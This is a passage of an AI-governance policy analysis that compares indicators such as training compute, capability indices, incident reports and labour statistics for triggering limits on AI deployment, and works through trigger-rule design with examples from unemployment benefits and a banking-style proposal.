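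### Training compute

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover. The amount is fixed before a model's release. The developer holds the records, and so does its cloud provider if the developer rents chips. The figure rarely needs revising, and it applies to one model and one company.

Legislators care about what a model can do, and they chose training compute as a proxy because larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models. Developers now also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each request, for example by having it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The training total doesn't include this extra computing.

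Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, calculates how inference, the computing a model uses to perform a task, affects the legal thresholds. Earlier research suggested that using ten times more inference improves performance about as much as using 3 to 10 times more computing in training. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, might match one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference. Nobody could afford that for every request, but someone who wanted only a few very good answers, such as instructions for making a weapon, might pay for it.

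Ord wants to keep the thresholds. Gains from extra inference often level off, and models with large training runs benefit from it too, so the most capable models will probably still exceed the thresholds. Ord suggests a lower threshold for models specially trained to reason at length, or capability tests that assume a large inference budget. The EU's AI Act allows for capability tests, but California's SB 53 does not.

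*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checked Ord's exchange rate against benchmark results. One group of models needed 1.6 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, to score 70 per cent on a set of hard science questions. Models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300, about a fourteenth as many. The paper's general estimate is higher, at about 25 times more inference for each tenfold reduction in training compute. Making up for a thousandfold gap in training compute would therefore take roughly 3,000 times more inference at the first rate and 16,000 times more at the second, compared with Ord's figure of 10,000.

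It is less clear that a small model could use that much inference. In every half-year of the data, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher with the same number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference weakens the thresholds but does not make them useless. The work was part of a fellowship at MIRI, a research group whose proposed international treaty depends on such thresholds, so the conclusion favours MIRI's proposal. But the analysis also found that on most of the tests, newer models can use more tokens before their scores stop rising, which is unfavourable to the thresholds.

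The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured the effect by giving the same models increasingly large token budgets. *More compute, more capability* reports the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, with no change in their training compute. AISI had found that horizons at the smaller budget were doubling every 4.7 months, so the increase was equivalent to about 13 months of progress at that rate.

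The effect depends on the kind of work. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code it has written. A training threshold still identifies most of the models a regulator would want to watch, but it doesn't measure how much computing deployers use to run them.

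### Inference volume

Inference volume is the indicator closest to what a throttle would limit. The usual units are tokens, users and hours of chip time. Deployers have these figures almost immediately, because they bill many customers by the token and must allocate their chips. Cloud providers also know the chip hours. A total can be traced exactly to one company, and errors should be small, apart from accidental double counting when one company resells another's model.

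The public sees very little of this. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, lists some of the outside evidence, including data showing that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist. That estimate is an upper bound that assumes all the agents run on cheap models. Figures like these help describe a trend but are much too imprecise to trigger a legal limit.

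The amount of work a token represents also changes. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that reasoning models increased tokens per task faster than the price per token fell, so completed tasks stopped getting cheaper for buyers. If a deployer's token count doubles, its customers may be giving it twice as much work, or its models may be using twice as many tokens for the same work.

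The same number of chip hours can represent very different amounts of work. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. Newer chips also do more in an hour. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that improvements in inference can be much larger than a chip's raw speed suggests, and Epoch AI has built a separate index to measure them. Counting users is simpler but cruder, since a person who asks for a recipe counts the same as one who leaves a hundred agents running overnight.

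### Capability scores

Scores on capability tests are attractive indicators because they measure capability, which training compute only approximates. But no single test works for long, because a test hard enough for this year's models is too easy for next year's, which all score close to 100 per cent.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests into one scale. It used 41 when Epoch AI described it in mid-2026. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

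1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how sharply the score changes on either side. In Epoch AI's example, two tests, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML.

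Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties and slopes together, using tests that several models have taken to link the other models and tests. It sets the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A model needs at least four test scores between 10 and 90 per cent to get a rating.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5 in the same data, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That margin of about 3 points either way equals nearly three months of progress. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year from Fable 5's score, the record would have been about 168 by then. Bogaart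 and colleagues call the jump notable but point out that it is a single data point.

The index's estimates are less certain when a model does very well. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. This version estimates a model's capability to within 0.75 points when its test results are middling, but only to within 4 points when it scores 95 per cent on a test, because a test that is nearly too easy provides little information about how much better the model is. The index is therefore least precise for record-breaking models, which are the most likely to set off a trigger.

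Epoch AI also revises scores after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but by November Epoch AI was using 169. A trigger set at 168 would not have fired at first but would have fired later, though the model had not changed. Scores for older models also change. An earlier Epoch AI snapshot put Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but the later data put GPT-5.2 slightly ahead.

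Some score revisions come from changes in the method. In November Epoch AI changed its statistical approach to get better-justified margins of error (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). This moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average. The new formula cannot handle a perfect score, so Epoch AI trims it to 99.9 per cent. Within days, Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on that choice.

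Zhu's price study uses benchmark scores to adjust prices for model quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated fall in prices by 0.49 log points a year, about two-thirds of the main estimate of 0.73. A numerical threshold depends on the distances between models, which can therefore be unreliable even when the ranking is stable.

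The new ECI method gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Epoch AI put the chance that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72 per cent, and the chance that it was more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99 per cent. A rule could require a minimum probability before triggering a limit, which seems more sensible than treating a score of 168.1 as different from 167.9.

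Outsiders produce the index, but they depend on developers for access. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. They could test Fable 5, but its safeguards redirected about 8 per cent of the tasks in one index to an older model, so testers had to choose between measuring the model's underlying ability and measuring what customers got. For a throttle on deployment, what customers got is arguably the right measure, unless the company's own staff use the model without the safeguards.

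Anthropic also keeps its own version of the ECI, with hundreds of mostly private tests. Its scores are not comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's published account. The public index also has some ties to the industry. Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of DeepMind's safety researchers helped to write it, although Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

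A high ECI score, even an accurate one, is evidence that a model could be dangerous or useful, but much weaker evidence that it can replace a worker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave tasks from Epoch AI's own work to six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

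### Incident reports

Incident reports record things that have gone wrong. The developer has to notice the incident, decide whether it meets the legal definition and report it by the state's deadline. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which could be long after it happened if the model's failure was hard to notice. A report identifies the company, so the incident is easy to trace to it.

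The number of reports is a poor indicator because serious incidents are rare and small totals vary widely by chance. Suppose a company averages four reportable incidents a year and nothing about its models changes. If the incidents are independent, it will still have eight or more in about one year out of twenty. With six such companies, at least one would have eight or more about every four years. A company that improves its monitoring will also find more incidents, so its total could rise even as its models get safer.

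A single severe event, such as the ten deaths specified in the Kill Switch Act, is a better trigger than a count of incidents, but investigators may need months to establish that a model's conduct caused it.

### Revenue and spending

Revenue has the most settled rules of the six. Accountants follow common standards, auditors check the annual figures, and large listed companies in America publish results within about six weeks of the end of each quarter. Private companies choose when to publish, but a regulator could require them to file accounts. Revenue can be attributed to a single company, but not always to its AI business, because a company that builds a model into its search engine or office software cannot cleanly separate what the AI earned.

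Revenue also combines price with quantity, and AI prices are unusually hard to measure. Zhu found that they fell by about 10 per cent a year (0.10 log points) when measured with the methods statistical agencies use for software, and by about 52 per cent (0.73 log points) after adjusting for model quality. A deployer whose revenue stayed flat for a year would have supplied about 11 per cent more AI than the year before on the first measure, and about twice as much on the second.

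Estimates that track the cheapest model able to reach a fixed test score show far steeper price falls. Ruiloba Portilla finds a median fall of 73-fold a year, while a weighted average of the same data gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one outlying group. A revenue threshold can separate large companies from small ones, which is how existing laws use it, but revenue is a poor guide to how fast the supply of AI is growing.

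Revenue excludes a deployer's use of its own models. Stewart describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring", and none of that use counts as revenue. Total spending would include it, but would combine it with spending on training, salaries and data centres that won't open for years.

### Labour-market data

Official labour statistics are the most independent of the six families of indicators. In America the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys households every month and publishes the unemployment rate early the next month. The survey data neither come from deployers nor name them. The rate is usually revised only slightly, although the separate payroll job figures can change a lot. The rate was 4.1 per cent in October 2026, but it does not show how much of that unemployment, if any, was due to AI.

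Economists try to find out whether AI is raising unemployment by comparing occupations in which AI can do much of the work with those in which it can't. SIEPR's *AI's on the job* describes a 2026 Stanford conference where Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported that unemployment was rising a little in the occupations most exposed to AI, but much faster elsewhere. Hiring had weakened over the previous year and a half, mainly for manual work. If AI were already driving unemployment across the economy, the exposed occupations should have been doing worse than the others.

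Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the same event, has found a steady decline in hiring for some of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software engineering and call-centre support. Both findings can be right, because official figures classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer isn't counted as an unemployed programmer, so AI could close off entry to an occupation long before it raised unemployment among the people already in it. Brynjolfsson complained that "we're kind of flying blind" and wants better real-time data.

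The fastest figures on job cuts attributed to AI come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it counts the job cuts American employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts in November, 71 per cent more than in October. Employers attributed 20,992 of them to AI, more than 16 times the October figure, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Over the first 11 months of 2026, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160 per cent more than a year earlier, even though job cuts for all reasons had fallen by 41 per cent.

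These numbers are small relative to a labour force of about 170 million. Even if AI really caused all 142,393 of this year's cuts, and nobody affected found another job, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little to set off a trigger tied to it.

The monthly totals are also volatile. In November, Procter & Gamble announced that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Consumer products companies accounted for 16,807 of the cuts announced that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had the most of any state, with 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan probably explains much of the jump, and if the company carries it out gradually, most of the jobs still exist.

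Even an employer who sincerely gives a reason for job cuts may not know the cause. A company may install AI, lose customers and dismiss a tenth of its staff in the same quarter, and its managers may not know how many jobs they would have cut without the AI, but they still have to give a reason. In November employers blamed market and economic conditions for a third of the cuts and AI for 28 per cent (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). At many companies both must have played a part. The count also misses people whom employers decided not to hire, which is where Brynjolfsson finds the clearest effect.

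Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that the wider labour data did not support employers' explanations for the cuts. It also included a test from Challenger and Lightcast, a labour-data company, which is whether an employer's plan names the work that AI changes. A regulator could ask employers for the same detail and would get a better count, though this still wouldn't prove that AI caused the cuts.

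The evidence so far suggests that hiring has slowed in some occupations exposed to AI and that a growing number of employers cite AI when they cut jobs. It is not enough to quantify AI's share of national unemployment, the measure a labour-market trigger would ideally use.

### Speed against independence

The release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November shows how widely the indicators vary in when they arrive. Anthropic could count the tokens it served from the first minute. Epoch AI had a capability score within two days. Challenger published its November count on 3 December, and the official unemployment rate came out at about the same time. But the official rate is based on a survey about a single week near the middle of the month, so it covered at most the model's first few days on sale. Any jobs lost to the model would appear much later, after employers had adopted it and reorganised, and would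 be mixed in with jobs lost for every other reason.

Deployers hold most of the figures that arrive first. A regulator that wants to act within days therefore has to rely on the companies it might restrict, unless someone else meters their computing. Official statistics are independent of deployers but arrive later, and the regulator still has to work out whether AI caused any change in them. By then the deployers may have released another model. Capability scores come closest to being both quick and independent, but they cover only the models that outsiders can use, and they measure what a model can do rather than how much work deployers are giving it.

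| Indicator | Who holds the raw data | How soon it is available | Main honest errors | Can a change be traced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer; cloud provider if it rents chips | Before release, once per model | Misses capability gained from extra inference | Yes, to one model |
| Inference volume | Deployer; cloud provider for chip hours | Almost immediately, but rarely public | Tokens and chip hours do not equal a fixed amount of work | Yes, to one deployer, but not to its effects |
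| Capability scores | Independent testers and developers | Days after release; later revisions | About 3 points either way on the ECI, more for record scores; small test budgets understate ability | Yes, to one model |
| Incident reports | Developer | 72 hours to 15 days once the developer knows | Small numbers; better monitoring finds more | Yes, to one company, though cause may take months |
| Revenue and spending | Company and its auditors | About six weeks after each quarter if listed | Falling prices hide growth; revenue omits internal use | Yes, to one company, but not always to AI |
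| Official unemployment | Statistics agency | Monthly, early in the next month | Sampling error; long delay between adoption and job losses | No |
| Announced job cuts | Employers; Challenger collects them | Monthly, within days of the month's end | Plans rather than departures; one employer can move the total | To the employer and its stated reason, but not to a deployer |

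## How a trigger rule turns an indicator into an action

Once lawmakers have chosen an indicator, they still need a rule for whether each new figure should tighten a limit, loosen it or leave it unchanged. The figures are noisy and arrive late, so a rule that responds quickly will sometimes change the limit because of noise, but waiting for more figures to confirm a change delays the response further.

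### The rule in symbols

Call the indicator's value in month t x(t), and its average over the latest w months A(t):

A(t) = [x(t) + x(t − 1) + … + x(t − w + 1)] / w

The rule then has two lines:

- Tighten when A(t) has been above H for k months in a row.
- Release when A(t) falls below L, where L is lower than H.

While the average is between L and H, the limit does not change. Suppose the indicator is unemployment, w is 3, k is 2, H is 8 per cent and L is 6.5 per cent. If the three-month average is 7.9, 8.1, 8.3, 7.4, 6.8 and 6.4 per cent over six months, the limit tightens in the third month and loosens in the sixth.

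The indicator x can be a level, such as a capability score, or a rate of change, such as the rise in that score over a year. A level makes sense if the danger begins at a recognisable point, such as when a model can help an amateur build a weapon. A rate makes sense if the problem is change that happens too fast for employers or security teams to adjust.

Measurement error also affects the choice of trigger. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, estimates time horizons as AISI does, but for a 50 per cent chance of success. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked those estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A trigger set at 24 hours might therefore fire when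 the true figure was 10 hours or 55. This makes a growth trigger safer for time horizons, though not for every indicator, as the instability of Zhu's price trend showed.

A longer averaging window smooths out more noise but makes the average lag further behind the indicator. When an indicator rises steadily, a w-month average lags by (w − 1)/2 months, which is one month for a three-month average and five and a half months for a twelve-month average.

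The gap between H and L keeps the limit from repeatedly tightening and loosening. With a single threshold of 8 per cent, an average that wandered between 7.9 and 8.1 would change the limit every few months. But a wide gap keeps the limit in place after its cause has passed. Some release conditions combine several tests. Equitable Growth's *How to replace COVID relief deadlines with automatic 'triggers'* describes a bill that would have ended extra unemployment payments in a state only once the state's three-month average unemployment was below 7.5 per cent, the national average was below 5.5 per cent, and the national average had been falling for two months.

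Finally, the response can be a single step or a scale. A rule might cut a deployer's inference cap by 20 per cent when unemployment passes 8 per cent, or by 10 per cent for each percentage point above 8. If the true figure is 7.9 per cent but survey error raises it to 8.1, the single step cuts the cap by 20 per cent and the scale cuts it by 1 per cent. A scale works only for limits that can vary by degree, so it can't be used to ban a particular use.

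### False alarms and the price of waiting

Suppose the indicator's true value is below the threshold, but noise pushes the monthly figure over it 5 per cent of the time. The chance of a year without a false alarm is 0.95¹², or 54 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 46 per cent.

If the rule requires two crossings in a row, each pair of consecutive months has a 0.05² = 0.25 per cent chance of triggering it. A year contains eleven such pairs, so the chance of a false alarm in a year drops to about 3 per cent.

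That figure assumes independent months, but successive three-month averages are dependent because they share two of their three months. If the noise follows a normal distribution and each average has a 5 per cent chance of a false crossing, a false crossing is followed by another the next month about 36 per cent of the time, rather than 5 per cent. A designer who has already chosen a long window therefore gains much less from also requiring a second crossing.

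Waiting for the second crossing delays action by at least a month. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time of time horizons at 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by about 21 per cent in one month (2^(1/3.6) ≈ 1.21).

Delays also add up. If the figures arrive a month late, the three-month average lags by another month, and waiting for a second crossing adds a third month, the horizon grows by 78 per cent before the limit tightens. The best public models in METR's update manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and three months of growth at that pace would take them to 48 hours.

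Requiring two crossings in a row adds exactly one month of delay only if the monthly figure always crosses the threshold during a real surge. Noise can keep the figure below the threshold during a surge just as easily as it can push it above when there is none. If each month's figure has an 80 per cent chance of crossing during a real surge, the average wait is 1.25 months for one crossing and 2.8 months for two in a row.

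Whether to wait for a second crossing depends on how the harm of a needless limit compares with the harm of a late one. Suppose the chance of a real surge is one in four each year. Requiring a second crossing cuts the chance of a false alarm by 43 percentage points, but it delays a needed limit in a quarter of years. If the delay is a month, waiting does less harm overall as long as a needless tightening does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as the month's delay. Lawmakers would need to put at least a rough value on both harms to defend any choice of k.

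### A growth trigger on Epoch AI's scores

Epoch AI's published scores show how much these choices matter in practice. In this example, the indicator is the monthly rise in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), H is 1 point a month (12 a year), and k is 1. The average monthly rise over w months is the total rise over that period divided by w.

Twelve points a year is about halfway between two growth rates that Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025. It estimated that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A good trigger would have fired soon after April 2024 and not before.

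The table applies the rule to the best score at the end of each month from January 2023 to December 2025. The 24-month version cannot start before December 2023 because the scores begin two years earlier.

| Window | Release below (points a year) | When the limit would have been on |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | March–August 2023; May–July 2024; September–October 2024; December 2024–February 2025; April–September 2025; November 2025 |
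| 6 months | 6 | March–August 2023; May 2024 onwards |
| 12 months | 12 | December 2024–November 2025 |
| 12 months | 6 | December 2024 onwards |
| 24 months | 12 or 6 | August 2025 onwards |

The six-month window detects the acceleration within weeks but also gives a false alarm a year early. GPT-4 raised the best score by 7.2 points in March 2023, but over the following year the best score rose by less than one more point. Requiring two crossings in a row would only have delayed the tighter limit from March to April 2023, because a single jump stays in the window for six months.

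With one threshold for tightening and release, the six-month version switches the limit on six times in three years. Lowering the release threshold, L, to 6 points a year reduces this to two, one false alarm and one lasting limit, and neither starts later. Of all the changes in the table, this one improves the rule with the smallest drawback. It also matters for the twelve-month version, where growth fell to 11.7 points in December 2025. That was 0.3 points below the tightening threshold, so a single threshold would have released the limit.

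The longer windows avoid the false alarm but fire eight and sixteen months after April 2024. The 24-month version required a rise of 24 points, and the measured rise in December 2024 was 23.7. An upward revision of a third of a point, well within the usual margin of error of about 3 points, would have brought the first tightening forward by eight months.

A rough calculation shows why short windows give imprecise rates. If each of two scores has a margin of 3 points and the errors are independent, the difference between them has a margin of 3√2, or 4.2. Over a six-month window, that becomes 8.5 points a year either way, which is more than the difference in rate between the slow period and the fast one. The margin falls to 4.2 points a year over twelve months and 2.1 over 24. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so some of the error may cancel out, but the early scores have margins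 much wider than 3 points. The 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7.

A real regulator would have done worse than the table shows. The scores come from a fit made at the end of 2025, using test results that nobody had in 2023, and the threshold comes from growth rates that nobody could have known then. Even with that data, Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the date of the acceleration runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also says that real accelerations may be more gradual than its method assumes.

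The latest record is less ambiguous. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. That is 20 points above the best score of a year earlier. The two scores come from different versions of the index, but the usual revisions are too small to bring the rise below 12 points.

### What triggers would have done for unemployment benefits

The economists Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022) ran a much more thorough version of this exercise on unemployment benefits. Their University of Chicago working paper, *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, compares possible triggers with what Congress did in and after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09.

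They simulated the working lives of individuals week by week, grouped by state, so that the totals matched official flows into and out of work. They then applied 18 versions of an automatic extension to the years 2001 to 2015. The versions combined three choices:

- An early trigger based on change, which would add 0, 26 or 52 weeks of benefit for six months once national unemployment met Sahm's half-point test.
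- A trigger based on the level of state unemployment, with one, three or four tiers. The three-tier version added 26 weeks at 6.5 per cent, 39 at 7.5 and 52 at 8.5. The four-tier version also added 13 weeks at 5.5.
- A hard or soft landing. When the trigger switched off, people already on extended benefits either lost their remaining weeks at once or kept some or all of them.

The case for the early trigger is that levels respond slowly. National unemployment did not reach 6.5 per cent until October 2008, ten months into the recession.

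Before running the 18 versions, they checked whether the early trigger should use state or national figures. State figures could catch a local slump sooner, but they gave many false alarms, partly because statisticians later revised the figures. Unemployment often stayed flat or fell in the six months after a state trigger fired. When the national trigger fired, state unemployment never fell over the next six months, and in about half of cases it rose by at least one percentage point. The national trigger also missed few of the steep rises that state figures caught. Designers of an AI rule face the same choice between one company's figures and an industry total, but with only a handful of large deployers, the total would smooth out less noise than national unemployment figures do.

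The study by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that early triggers paid benefits in healthier labour markets than past extensions had. Congress's improvised extensions covered about as many extra weeks as common proposals for automatic triggers, but concentrated them more in weak labour markets. The study also found that automatic triggers would have cost almost no more than Congress spent anyway.

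The second finding counts against the assumption that rules beat discretion, but it depends on how the study measured success. Help that arrives at the start of a recession goes to a labour market that has not weakened much yet, so an early trigger can hardly score well on targeting. Targeting is a fair standard for benefits meant for people who have been out of work for six months, but it would be a poor one for a throttle on AI deployment that is meant to act before harm occurs.

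Relying on Congress to keep extending emergency unemployment benefits is risky. These benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum extension dropped from 67 weeks to none. In MIT Economics' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*, Gruber says the main advantage of automatic triggers is certainty for the people who depend on the money. Deployers and their customers would also value certainty, because they sign contracts and build systems months ahead.

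AEI is more concerned about cost. It examined a plan from Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet to bring back pandemic-style benefits whenever unemployment crossed set levels, and concluded that the plan would have greatly expanded federal payments in both of the last two recessions. The two results are compatible because a trigger's cost depends mostly on the action it sets off. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues tested extra weeks of benefits similar to those Congress had already granted, while AEI examined a more generous package.

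### Mehta's buffers for models inside laboratories

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a conference paper from July, borrows its trigger design from banking. Under the Basel III rules, agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, a bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money. Riskier loans require more of this money, the largest banks face stricter requirements, and regulators can raise the requirement for every bank during a credit boom. The paper proposes an equivalent of each of these rules for AI developers, along with public disclosure, shutdown plans prepared in advance and a regulator with its own technical staff.

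The plan covers only models that developers use inside their own laboratories, for research, testing and production. Mehta gives three reasons: the most capable versions usually run there first, most current rules apply only when a model reaches the market, and starting with internal use avoids regulating public releases twice. The plan could extend to public releases later, but for now it would not limit how many customers a deployer serves.

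The main measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk, a proxy for how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the amount of computing used to train the model. A is autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is reach, the share of users and other systems that the model could affect, relative to the model with the widest reach.

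Mehta gives the example of an imaginary research agent, Model X, with about 400 users inside one laboratory. It took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It can use many tools and work for long periods but cannot deploy code by itself, so A is 0.70. R is 0.15, which is high for an internal tool, because the agent writes to a software pipeline that feeds live products. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

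The developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so instead of that number the rule uses the highest values that A and R could have, 0.85 and 0.25. Those values give 6.4 × 10²⁵, which exceeds an illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. A company that discloses less therefore gets a higher score, and the regulator does not have to prove what the company left out, as it usually would.

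Two other measures then determine how much protection the model needs. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave and gives less weight to testers who are less independent or have less access. The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

| Measure | Model X | Standard for the top tier | Result |
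|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk, upper estimate | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ or more puts a model in it | In the top tier |
| Weighted red-team hours | 588 | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| Robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Too brittle |

Testers spent 1,680 hours on Model X. The developer's own team worked 1,200 of those hours, and each counts as 0.3 of an hour. A national institute's 80 hours count as 32 because it had limited access. The total is still 412 weighted hours short. The institute could close that gap with 1,030 more hours at its present access, or 412 with full access to the model's internals.

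Model X would then lose most of its outside network access and its connection to the software pipeline until an independent audit. It could not gain new users or tools, and it would need an independent evaluation before anyone reconsidered its tier. The freeze on new users and tools is a real limit on deployment, though a small one.

The Capability Surge Index is a trigger for the whole industry rather than for individual models. It combines the trailing growth rate of compute-at-risk across the most important laboratories with two faster signals, results on dangerous-capability tests and the trend in scores on agent tasks. Requirements tighten for everyone when the index rises and relax when progress levels off. Mehta wants a window of weeks to a few quarters, much shorter than in banking.

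Any trailing measure lags, so the plan adds triggers that act immediately. If a model crosses a threshold on a dangerous-capability test that the rules named in advance, controls tighten at once. Combining the two seems right because averaging suits slow, noisy changes but isn't needed for a single clear event.

The industry-wide trigger, the surge index, works by guided discretion, which means that an official decides what to require, even though Mehta writes in the summary that faster progress "automatically triggers stronger safeguards". Mehta takes this arrangement from banking, where the reference figure is the credit-to-GDP gap. The gap measures how far the ratio of lending to GDP has risen above its long-run trend. Mehta leaves the decision to a person because neither the index nor the gap can distinguish a dangerous boom from a healthy one. The whole scheme would start as a voluntary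 pilot, because the two American agencies Mehta has in mind have no power to require reports or enforce limits.

Scoring A and R relative to the industry's leaders is a weakness of the formula, though the paper treats it as a strength. If every laboratory's models become twice as autonomous in a year, every A stays the same. An older model's score falls as newer ones overtake it, although it is as dangerous as before. The surge index would then reflect growth in training compute but not a general rise in autonomy or reach, unless the two quicker signals detected it. Fixed scales for A and R would solve this but would need regular updates.

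Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has three limits. AI capability has no equivalent of the accounts auditors use to check a bank's capital. No market constantly reprices a laboratory's risk, as markets do for banks. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but no one can undo the spread of a misbehaving AI system. Mehta also raises the objection that ratios and tiers might look rigorous without being so, and answers that a pilot should test the measures first. This is reasonable, since the thresholds are illustrative and the paper reports no experiments. Mehta also proposes checks against companies that manipulate the measures.

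### Releasing a limit when capability keeps rising

A level trigger on the best capability score, used alone, creates a permanent limit once it is reached, because a record score cannot fall. A throttle set to tighten at an ECI score of 145 would have done so in April 2025 and would still be on, with the record now at 174. A level trigger on unemployment can switch off because unemployment usually comes back down after a recession.

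A growth trigger can release a limit once progress slows. Suppose the record score rises by only 5 points over the next year, to 179. The twelve-month rule with L at 6 would then lift the limit, even though the record would be higher than at any time while the limit was on. The models would be no safer than before, but society would have had time to adjust. Release on growth alone therefore suits harms that come from speed, such as job losses that outpace retraining, but not the danger from a model that can help to build weapons.

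Mehta defends relaxing limits during plateaus because rules that visibly loosen are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten. That may well be true, but it is a reason to think the rule will last, and offers little evidence that the danger has passed.

Lawmakers could instead let the threshold rise on a schedule, for example by starting it at the May 2024 record of 132.3 and adding 12 points a year. By November 2026 it would stand at 162.3, almost 12 points below the actual record. If progress then stopped, the limit would stay on for about another year while the threshold caught up. Under a growth trigger, a surge no longer counts once it leaves the measurement window. Under a schedule, the limit stays on until the average pace since the start falls back to what lawmakers allowed.

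A third option is to measure growth against its own recent trend, as the credit gap does for lending, but such a rule adapts too easily to faster growth. In December 2025 the record had risen by 11.7 points in twelve months, below its 24-month average of 14.1 points a year. The rule would therefore have pointed towards release, even though capability was growing about 40 per cent faster than before April 2024.

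The pace may have changed again since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If that pace continues, a limit with H at 12 points a year will never be lifted. But with a threshold high enough to avoid this, say 30 points, the limit would not have been triggered at any point in the acceleration of 2024 and 2025. Somebody therefore has to make a new decision from time to time to reset H, even if the rule runs automatically in between.

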